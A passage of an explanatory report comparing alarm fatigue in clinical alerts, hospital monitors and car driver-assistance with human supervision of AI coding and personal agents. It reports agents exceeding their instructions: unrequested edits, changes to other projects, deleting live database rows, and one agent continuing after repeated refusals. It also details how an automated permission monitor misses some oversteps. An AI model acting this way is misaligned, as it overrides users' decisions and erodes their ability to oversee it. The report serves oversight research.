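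To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly launched reminders and the monthly acceptance rates of 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the rest had no clear pattern.

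This is weak evidence against desensitisation. Six reminders are few, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands a year, so they may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The two accounts are also hard to separate for repeated reminders. A doctor who dismisses the same reminder about the same patient for the fourth time may be overloaded, used to it, or right that it is still irrelevant.

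Clinicians' first response to an alert strongly predicted their later responses. If they had dismissed a reminder about a patient, they dismissed later repeats 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. For drug warnings the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Part of the explanation must be that the original reason for dismissing the alert still held. But people may also settle a question once and then stop considering it, as Langer's idea of premature commitment would suggest. If so, a user who decides that an agent's first unrequested edit was harmless may let later edits of the same kind pass without checking them.

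Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings overall. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9%, about four times the rate for doctors. Because acceptance was already so low, the study could show little about what reduced it further.

The study compared clinicians without assigning them to receive more or fewer alerts, so the size of the effects is uncertain. Nobody assessed which dismissals were mistakes, so the study gives no catch rate or false refusal rate.

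### Bedside monitors

Hospital monitors interrupt people far more often than medical records do. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, logged 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, with an average of one every 30 seconds in the two busier ones. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, define alarm fatigue as sensory overload, emotional strain and a gradual loss of responsiveness after repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms. A non-actionable alarm requires no action but can still be accurate, as when a monitor reports a heart rate slightly over its limit in a patient who is fine.

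Earlier studies estimated that such alarms make up 72% to 99% of monitor alarms in intensive care, according to *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026). The share was over 99% in a children's hospital where researchers filmed nurses at work. The nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond, according to a US government summary of *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017).

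However, nurses responded faster to serious alarms. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that they took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm, against 10.4 minutes for others. In the Swedish data, the median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the high-severity time, while fewer than five added a second to the low-severity time. At one alarm every 30 seconds, that implies a delay of about one second for serious alarms and 25 seconds for minor ones. Staff kept reacting quickly to alarms marked as serious, although they can confirm an alarm without giving the patient much thought.

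This is encouraging for human supervision only if something marks the serious cases. A monitor sorts its alarms by severity before anyone hears them. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may list the deletion in the same format as twenty harmless changes, so the user has to sort them by severity.

Nurses in the children's hospital study also seemed to tire. Their response times rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours if the increase compounds. The alarms may not be the cause, because long shifts tire people anyway. Bonafide and colleagues suspected that long-term exposure to non-actionable alarms mattered more than recent exposure. That is hard to reconcile with Ancker and colleagues' finding that responses to new reminders did not fade. Neither study followed people from their first alarm onwards, so neither shows how exposure over months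 or years affects them.

Alarm fatigue may also harm the people who experience it. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout, but this does not show which causes the other. Michels and colleagues found that researchers usually measure alarm fatigue by questionnaire and rarely in the laboratory, so exhausted nurses may simply report more of both.

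Someone who has stopped relying on alerts may not feel tired by them. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said of a poor record system's alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A low fatigue score could therefore mean that the alerts are good or that people have stopped relying on them. A survey that asked users whether supervising an agent wears them out would have the same ambiguity.

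If harmless alarms cause the neglect, removing them should reverse it. Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine studies of hospital alarm management from 2020 to 2025. The largest reduction they cite came from a children's unit, where adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% cut alarms that required no action by up to 43%. Other units changed electrodes daily, trained staff or combined several measures, and several reported fewer alarms or less fatigue. But one unit had more alarms after nurses set limits for each patient, and a meta-analysis cited in the review found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

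Few of the studies measured what happened to patients, so they do not show that nurses with fewer alarms catch more emergencies. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, also found little direct evidence on how well staff watched patients afterwards or whether improvements lasted. Hospitals still have good reasons to remove useless alarms, but it is unproven that people who have learned to ignore alarms become attentive again once most of the useless ones are gone.

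### How far a false alarm resembles a minor overstep

False alarms and minor oversteps both distract people from other work and usually turn out to be harmless. If people respond to oversteps as they do to alarms, they will check less as the harmless ones accumulate, especially when they are busy, when many arrive together, and when the same one keeps recurring. A quick and trustworthy way to check would slow this decline.

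But alarms alert operators to a possible problem, while users often have to discover an agent's overstep themselves. An agent that exceeds its authority without asking is more like a missed fault than a false alarm. Alarm research therefore applies best to what an agent brings to the user's attention, such as a request for approval or a note listing extra changes, and less well to oversteps that nobody mentions.

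Oversteps also differ from false alarms in what people can learn from them. A false alarm in a hospital is evidence about the monitor, not the patient, whereas an overstep is a real event, and the agent that caused it may later cause a worse one. Suppose half of all agents overstep in 2% of tasks and the other half in 20%. If a new agent oversteps on its first task, the chance that it belongs to the second group rises from 50% to 91%. A second overstep on the next task raises it to 99%, and further ones add very little. Users therefore have good reason to react strongly to a first overstep, much as people in the Berlin experiments changed their behaviour after a single failure. They have good reason to react much less to a tenth, but not to relax, because it doesn't lower the chance that the agent is in the second group.

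How much weight minor oversteps deserve depends on whether the agents that commit them also commit serious ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped almost as often when the result would be harmful as when it would not, which suggests that the prospect of harm did little to stop them. If that holds in ordinary use, a user who dismisses an unrequested edit as another false alarm is ignoring evidence of what the agent might do to an important file.

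## Cars that steer or brake when they should not

Driver assistance is the closest older parallel to overreach by an AI agent. The car does something the driver did not ask for, and the driver has to undo it, often within a second or two. Owners live with these systems for years and can usually switch them off, so their experience also provides evidence about people giving up on a system, which the laboratory studies mostly could not provide. The parallel is weaker in that a driver feels the wheel turn or the car slow down, while an agent's user may have to look for what it changed.

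### How the systems intervene and why they misfire

*Advanced driver assistance*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, describes several of these systems. Lane departure warning uses cameras to track the car's position in its lane, and beeps or vibrates the steering wheel or seat if the car begins to leave the lane when the driver has not signalled. Lane departure prevention also steers slightly, or brakes lightly on one side, to bring the car back. Front crash prevention warns of a collision ahead, and its stronger form, automatic emergency braking, applies the brakes when a crash is imminent.

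A lane system cannot directly detect whether the driver means to cross the line, so it relies on the turn signal. Many drivers change lanes without signalling, as Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) note in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*. The system then treats a deliberate move as a mistake and may steer against it. The camera has worked correctly, but the system has wrongly inferred what the driver wanted, much as an agent does when it edits a file the user meant to leave alone. Needless braking, by contrast, usually happens because the software reacts to an obstacle that isn't there.

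### How many owners leave the systems on

In several studies, IIHS researchers checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealerships for service. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, found that in 2016 lane systems were on in 51% of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers, while front crash prevention was on in 93%. Owners who had switched their lane system off were more likely to call its warnings distracting and unnecessary.

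An alert can be correct and still seem unnecessary to the driver. In IIHS's *lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, lead researcher Ian Reagan explains that lane alerts can sound fairly often in ordinary driving when there is no imminent danger. Warnings of a collision ahead are much rarer, and drivers find them less annoying.

The gap between 51% and 93% probably overstates how differently owners felt about the two systems. Drivers could turn off most of the lane systems with a single button, but not front crash prevention. The lane system on Volvo's XC90, which drivers could only turn off through several steps in a menu, was on in 86% of cars.

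Cox and colleagues repeated the count in 2023 and found lane systems on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles from six manufacturers.

| Manufacturer | Vehicles | Main lane warning | How to switch it off | Any lane function on | Steering or braking function on* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | Vibration or sound | Button or menu | 99% | 97% |
| Volvo | 724 | Vibration | Mostly menu | 93% | 89% |
| Ford | 325 | Vibration | Button | 78% | 35% |
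| Honda | 374 | Vibration, then sound | Button or menu | 75% | 56% |
| Hyundai | 202 | Sound | Button | 63% | 58% |
| Kia | 41 | Sound | Button | 56% | 46% |

*Share of the vehicles that had this function.

Mazda and Volvo made up 60% of the vehicles. Without them, the overall figure would be about 73%, still well above 51%. Emergency braking was on in 93% of the 293 vehicles the researchers could check. The sample was small because most newer cars either don't let drivers turn the system off or turn it back on at the next start.

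At Ford, 42% of owners had the warning on but the steering function off. Unless the cars were delivered with those settings, these drivers wanted to be warned about a drift and to correct it themselves. Factory settings do affect these figures. Mazda appears to have delivered its cars with an optional speed warning off, and only 2% of Mazdas had the audible version on. A function that is on may likewise only mean that the owner never changed the setting.

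Neither study counted how often each car had intervened, but mileage is a rough substitute. In 2023, each additional 10,000 miles was associated with a 2% lower likelihood that the lane system was on, and use also fell with mileage in 2016. If the 2% compounds, a car with 50,000 more miles than another would be about 10% less likely to have its system on. This pattern is consistent with annoyance building up, though people who drive a lot may differ from others in many ways.

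### Phantom braking

Drivers call sudden slowing with nothing in the way "phantom braking". In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into 695,000 Tesla cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It concerned slowing while Tesla's adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was controlling the car's speed. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes the typical complaint. A car at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override it.

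Phantom braking in these cars was minor overreach on a large scale. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints about it. With Tesla's records added and duplicates removed, the total was about 25,900, or roughly one report for every 27 cars. None of the reports involved a crash. NHTSA required nothing of Tesla because the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

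Complaints are a poor guide to how drivers reacted. They rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, and tended to come around the time of news coverage and a recall. They later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, so needless braking may have become less common. But complaints would also have fallen if owners had stopped using the system, got used to the braking or decided that reporting it was pointless.

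Needless braking can be dangerous. By April 2024, when NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of emergency braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords, it had received 1,294 complaints. Those complaints and Honda's records included 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may have been related to the problem. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them it was normal. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded a similar case covering about 295,000 other Hondas (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025).

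### Off, watched more closely or ignored

When a car steers or brakes needlessly, the driver can switch the function off, keep it on and watch it more closely, or keep it on and pay it no more attention than before. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and a test version of Full Self-Driving for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation*, and found examples of the first two responses to phantom braking. One driver stopped using the system for about a month after the car slowed from 80 mph to about 40 on a clear interstate with traffic behind. Another used it only when no other cars were near. A third, whose car repeatedly braked on an empty desert road, kept using it but felt the need to be ready at any moment.

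One interview describes a car that twice moved into the left lane of a quiet divided highway for no apparent reason. The driver moved it back each time. The third time, another car was alongside, and the driver switched the system off. Only the third move was dangerous, so it is impossible to tell whether the driver gave up because of the repetition or the danger.

Others only restricted what the car could do. One participant had turned off automatic lane changes because the car made too many, but still used Autopilot. Another turned Autopilot off for one freeway corner where the map was wrong, then turned it back on. This resembles narrowing an agent's permissions, and it keeps most of the benefit.

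Closer supervision also led drivers to intervene unnecessarily. One driver braked by hand about 80% of the time when traffic ahead slowed, despite being "pretty sure" that the car would have stopped. Another pointed out that after you intervene, you can't know what the car would have done. A driver who always takes over early rarely finds out that it was unnecessary and so may underrate the car, whereas people in the flight simulator who rarely checked could overrate the machine.

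There is much less evidence on the third response. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) describes a Tesla user who had intervened when the car felt unsafe but grew more comfortable the more they drove, which does not necessarily mean they paid less attention. Nordhoff and De Winter cite their earlier finding that some Autopilot users drove without their hands on the wheel, tricked the car into registering attention, or slept, but nothing connects that behaviour to phantom braking.

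Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of participants were men. People who had stopped using the system for good were unlikely to be in the sample, so the interviews show which responses occur but not how common each is.

Trust does not necessarily fall after a car stops unexpectedly. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal*, older adults rode in an autonomous car and rated their trust in it out of ten. The average was 7.1 before the journeys, 9.2 after an unexpected stop and 9.0 after an expected one. But an unexpected stop can be necessary, so these ratings are little evidence of how phantom braking affects trust.

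The dealership counts can identify only one of the three responses, switching the system off, and only if it was off on the day of the visit. Some Mazdas had a button that disabled the lane system for a single trip, which the counts would have missed. A driver who left the system on could be responding to every warning or, as in alarm fatigue, no longer noticing any of them. Telling these drivers apart would require records of their steering, braking and gaze before and after a misfire. No published study appears to have tracked drivers through phantom braking in this way.

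### When switching off is a mistake

The standard account of why people abandon machines is *Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman, who led the flight-simulator experiments, and Victor Riley, who studied when people choose to use automation. They distinguished misuse, relying on automation too much, from disuse, neglecting or underusing it. They argued that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers choose how readily an alarm sounds without considering how rare the real event is.

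The dealership counts broadly fit this account, since owners were more likely to switch off the system that bothered them more often. But many lane warnings are correct, because the car really is crossing the line. Accurate but unnecessary interventions seem to be enough to make people switch a system off. That matters for AI agents, whose extra actions may be competent but unwanted.

Disuse is a mistake only if the machine would have done more good than harm, which depends on how much it helps and how often it misfires. The benefit of emergency braking is large. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that these systems cut rear-end crashes by about half, based on data covering 98 million vehicles. In a later analysis, MITRE found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

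Lane departure warning has a much smaller benefit. Cox and colleagues cite reductions of 3% to 11% in the relevant crashes, and slightly larger reductions for systems that steer. These figures probably understate the benefit of leaving the system on, because they compare cars with and without the equipment, and many owners had switched it off. If only half of the equipped cars had it on, and the drivers who left it on were otherwise similar to those who didn't, the reduction for those cars would be roughly 6% to 22%.

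Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a lane-departure crash costing $50,000, and a lane warning cuts that chance by 10%. The warning is worth $5 a year. If it sounds needlessly twice a day, it is worth keeping only if the driver would pay less than about 0.7 cents to avoid each needless beep. Now suppose the driver also has a one in 100 chance each year of a rear-end crash costing $20,000, and emergency braking halves that chance. The braking is worth $100 a year, so two needless stops a year are worth accepting if each costs less than $50, including any risk that the car behind fails to stop.

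On these assumptions, it can be reasonable to switch off a lane warning that often beeps needlessly, but switching off emergency braking usually gives up a net benefit, with some exceptions. Ford lets owners of the F-150 pickup turn emergency braking off because they may mount equipment such as a snow plough on the front bumper. The F-150 was the only Ford in the count that allowed this, and 14% of its owners had done so.

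Tesla drivers who stopped using Autopilot after phantom braking also had good reason to. Emergency braking is a separate function in these cars and keeps working when Autopilot is off, so these drivers mainly gave up convenience, unless Autopilot itself prevents crashes. The regulator did not try to establish in its investigation whether it does.

Drivers can't easily make this calculation from experience. They feel every misfire, but may not notice when gentle steering prevents a crash. And nobody can detect a 10% cut in a one-in-1,000 risk from their own driving. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging the value of the automated and manual options among the causes of both misuse and disuse. With safety systems, people who misjudge this tend to err towards switching off. With an AI agent, they may well err the other way, because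 they see the time saved every day while a serious overstep is rare. They may be too slow to switch the agent off, or too quick to turn on auto-approval.

### What redesign did to use

IIHS credits better design for much of the rise in lane-system use from 51% to 87%. Its *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* concludes that carmakers have largely solved the problem of annoying alerts. But carmakers changed several things at once, and the 2023 study covered a different mix of cars, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

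The evidence for gentler warnings is fairly good. In 2016, lane alerts that vibrated were 16% more likely to be switched on than those that beeped. In a large field study that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers who could choose between a vibrating seat and a beep preferred the vibrating seat by nine to one.

Drivers also seem to prefer a car that corrects the drift to one that only warns about it. In 2016, systems that could steer or brake were 35% more likely to be on than those that could only warn. The difference was 54% in the 2023 study, but just 22 of its cars had warning-only systems. Those systems were on in all 12 Mazdas but only one of the 10 Hyundais, so the 54% figure deserves little weight.

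Drivers' acceptance also depends on how the car intervenes. IIHS researchers drove cars from Ford, General Motors, Honda and Volvo at 50 mph and compared how their lane systems responded to a drift. *Early, Gentle Input May Make Lane Departure Prevention More Accepted* reports that slight steering nudges and subtle braking as the car starts to drift are the key to getting drivers to use these systems. The systems that more owners had left on intervened earlier and prevented more drifts. The comparison covered only four manufacturers, but it suggests that people accept unrequested corrections that are small, early and usually match what they wanted. An agent that asks permission for everything could therefore annoy its user more than one that quietly makes good corrections, although a driver can feel a nudge and overrule it at once, which an agent's user may not be able to do.

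Carmakers also made the systems harder to switch off. In 2016 nearly all lane systems had an off button, but by 2023 slightly over half were controlled through a settings menu instead. Lane systems were on in 93% of cars with a menu control and 81% of those with a button. After adjusting for manufacturer and other factors, Cox and colleagues found that menu-controlled systems were 15% more likely to be on. Mazda sold both designs, and almost every owner left the system on either way, so a menu may matter little when people already like the system. For other makes, some of the increase may come from owners who would have pressed a button but didn't look for the menu setting.

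## Permission prompts in coding agents

Developers who use Claude Code can turn off permission prompts from within the prompt itself, whereas drivers have to find a button or menu to silence a lane warning. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or use the network. An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation describes the action ("Run the test suite"), shows the exact command and asks whether to proceed. The user can choose "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" for similar commands, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", or "No". In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user.

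Answering "Yes" to a permission prompt approves one action. For a shell command, "Don't ask again" saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository, so a single click by a tired user can have effects for months. Refusing takes more effort than approving, because "No" stops the agent's work unless the user types a reason for the agent to use as guidance as it continues.

Permission prompts depend on the type of action, whether or not the user asked for it. Tests that the user requested can trigger a prompt, while an unrequested edit triggers none if the user has already allowed edits for the session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

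Users can also find it hard to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information; some reports had both problems. The command "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

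### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people answer these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment, away from their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

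Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same set. Subtraction from Anthropic's published totals gives the number of commands that both blocked or both let through.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught only 5% of the commands the automated check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so a tester reviewing whatever auto mode let through would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

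Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like fatigue, but tiring over the session can't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some testers may have already had a habit of approving prompts, not understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

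Fatigue may not explain the whole fall in the catch rate. Anthropic does not report whether the experimenters assigned session lengths and the position of the dangerous prompt, or whether these depended on how the testers worked. If they did depend on the testers, people who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Suppose careful testers always caught 20% of dangerous commands and hasty testers caught none. The catch rate would fall from 17% to 5% without anyone tiring if careful testers made up 85% of those who met the command early and 25% of those who met it late. That is a large shift, so fatigue probably caused some of the fall, but random assignment would be needed to say how much.

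Anthropic also doesn't give a false refusal rate for the testers, so the experiment can't separate worse judgement from less suspicion. If early in a session they refused 3% of harmless commands, the refusal rate for all prompts in everyday use, d′ was about 0.93. If false refusals stayed at 3% while the catch rate fell to 5%, d′ dropped to about 0.24, and the testers had become much worse at recognising danger. But if false refusals fell to 0.5%, d′ was still about 0.93 and only the criterion had moved.

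The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how well developers protect their own work. The testers had little to lose, which probably made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation wears people out but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the automated check is probably better than a typical user at stopping blatantly dangerous commands.

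### What auto mode leaves unchecked

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an automated check on the agent's actions. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project folder because developers can inspect and undo those edits later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and edits outside the project, go to a separate model for checking. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders the flagged actions.

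On 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. That sample is small and includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. Asking an agent to "clean up the PR", for example, does not clearly authorise it to overwrite the history of the code. Yan cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the request was deliberately ambiguous. Auto mode therefore probably catches a smaller share of ambiguous oversteps than the 89% it catches of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone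 who reviews every action carefully.

The check also produces many false alarms, but the user rarely has to deal with them. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, these error rates imply about five blocks per 1,000 actions, four of them mistaken. A hospital monitor with that proportion of false alarms would wear out its staff. In auto mode, however, the agent usually responds to a block by trying a safer approach, and the user has to decide only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

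In Claude Code's auto mode, an unrequested edit to a file in the project folder goes through without any check. Users who switch from Manual to auto mode therefore lose some prompts that could have exposed a minor overstep, and must read the changes afterwards to find it. This now affects most Claude Code users, because Anthropic has made auto mode the usual starting mode on every plan, not just individual and team plans. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

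### What approval rates can show

Records of everyday use avoid the artificial setting of the experiment, but they are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approve 97%. The company suspects that many users approve by reflex, but it also says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 3% of actions were unwanted, a supervisor who judged every prompt correctly would also approve 97%.

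Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by habit. A plan usually appears once, before the work starts, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. But the option to refuse reads "No, keep planning", so many rejections are probably ordinary requests for changes, and the 39% can't be compared directly with the 3% rejection rate for permission prompts. Some other agents also ask for approval of larger units of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan and later the finished code changes.

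Users' settings are better evidence that people stop answering prompts altogether. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had either bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule to allow some shell commands. Most of these rules were broad. Many let the agent run any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

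Some of these people were still supervising their agents. Someone may turn off prompts for a test suite to save their attention for riskier commands. Bypassing every prompt is much less dangerous inside a sealed-off environment, the only place Anthropic recommends it. Some users check the finished code instead of approving each command.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It had a model grade how harmful each session was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. People evidently let some serious oversteps through. But users chose their own mode, and those with the riskiest work may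 have preferred to approve actions themselves, as Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes. The sessions also came only from accounts that shared their data, and the safety systems may not flag the two kinds of session equally often.

### Less watching or a different way of watching

Before auto mode existed, users who tired of prompts could turn on full auto-approval, which removed the prompts without adding another check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

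The rise in auto-approval could mean that people become less vigilant as they answer the same harmless prompt hundreds of times, and eventually stop reading the prompts or turn them off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users do not intervene in more than 90% of turns.

Anthropic argues instead that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this view, since people who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less.

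The move from prompts to auto-approval may not account for the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve each step and at another when they auto-approve, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, the two rates would have to be 1% and 21%. Anthropic does not report the two rates separately, but a gap that large seems unlikely. Experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons too. Anthropic suggests that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code's default settings steered new users towards step-by-step approval, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a default they never wanted.

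The reasons for interrupting also weaken the case that interruptions measure vigilance, because a person can interrupt often to steer the work and still miss a deleted file. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or "excessive", a group that may include some overreach. In 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements.

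Fewer interventions can also be a good sign, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

These figures suggest that many experienced users change how they supervise agents, but nobody has measured how much they catch with the new method. The experiment with 1,053 testers tested only step-by-step approval. A similar experiment could plant a harmful action in an auto-approved session and record whether and how quickly the user noticed it.

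Even people who stay closely involved may not be judging independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with a coding agent. At four points where two methods were defensible, a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's favoured method 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Yet more than half regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This shows how easily an agent can shape the decisions of someone who believes they are directing it, although agreeing with the agent was not a failure to catch errors, since neither method was wrong.

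### How overreach could add to the fatigue

None of these figures measures the effect of overreach. Most permission prompts concern actions that the user wants, such as running the tests. A tester who had approved 50 such commands had seen no sign of the agent doing anything wrong. If fatigue caused the fall from 17% to 5%, it came from answering prompts. A tester who had caught the agent in ten small oversteps might have tired in the same way or become suspicious, as students in the Berlin experiments did after seeing their diagnostic aid fail.

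Overreach could still contribute by adding prompts, since an agent that attempts extra actions needs permission more often. The direct effect is probably small. If one prompt in ten concerns an action outside the task, 45 of the first 50 are still necessary. Overreach would add many more prompts if each refusal led to another request. Agents often look for a different route after a refusal, and the user may have to judge that one as well. One developer in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on anyway. The developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

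Harmless oversteps could also make people less alert to unusual requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 practitioners about permissions, 63.6% said they checked a request more closely when it was unexpected, but 33.6% said they had become less careful with prompts over time. A request to do something outside the task should stand out at first, but if an agent makes such requests every day and they always prove harmless, users will come to expect them and may stop checking them closely. Some will click "don't ask again" or turn on auto-approval. After that, the agent can overstep in the same way without a prompt, and the user will see only the result.

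## Supervising an assistant that oversteps seven times in a day

Most people who supervise AI agents will not be developers, and the prompts they answer will concern their money, messages and calendars rather than shell commands. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervise a simulated assistant through one day of preparing for a trip. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 served the stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and 7 went slightly beyond them, such as adding $12 of travel insurance.

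The assistant followed a script, so every participant saw the same 18 actions. A plain sentence described each action, including the recipient, amount or data involved, but nothing marked the seven oversteps as going beyond the task. Participants had instructions to make decisions as if "supervising a new assistant".

### Three ways of giving permission

One group allowed or denied every action by hand. For another, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance, approved eight and left ten, including all seven oversteps, for the person to decide. The remaining group wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it. Five harmless actions, such as looking up travel times, fell outside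 these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Oversteps blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | High, at most 97.1%* |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

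*"Never" rules alone stopped 11 of this group's 385 required actions.

Standing rules blocked the fewest oversteps. After statistical adjustment, the share they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval by hand and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Yan applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study runs several tests. The difference from approval by hand remained statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the difference from automated review narrowly did not (p = 0.068).

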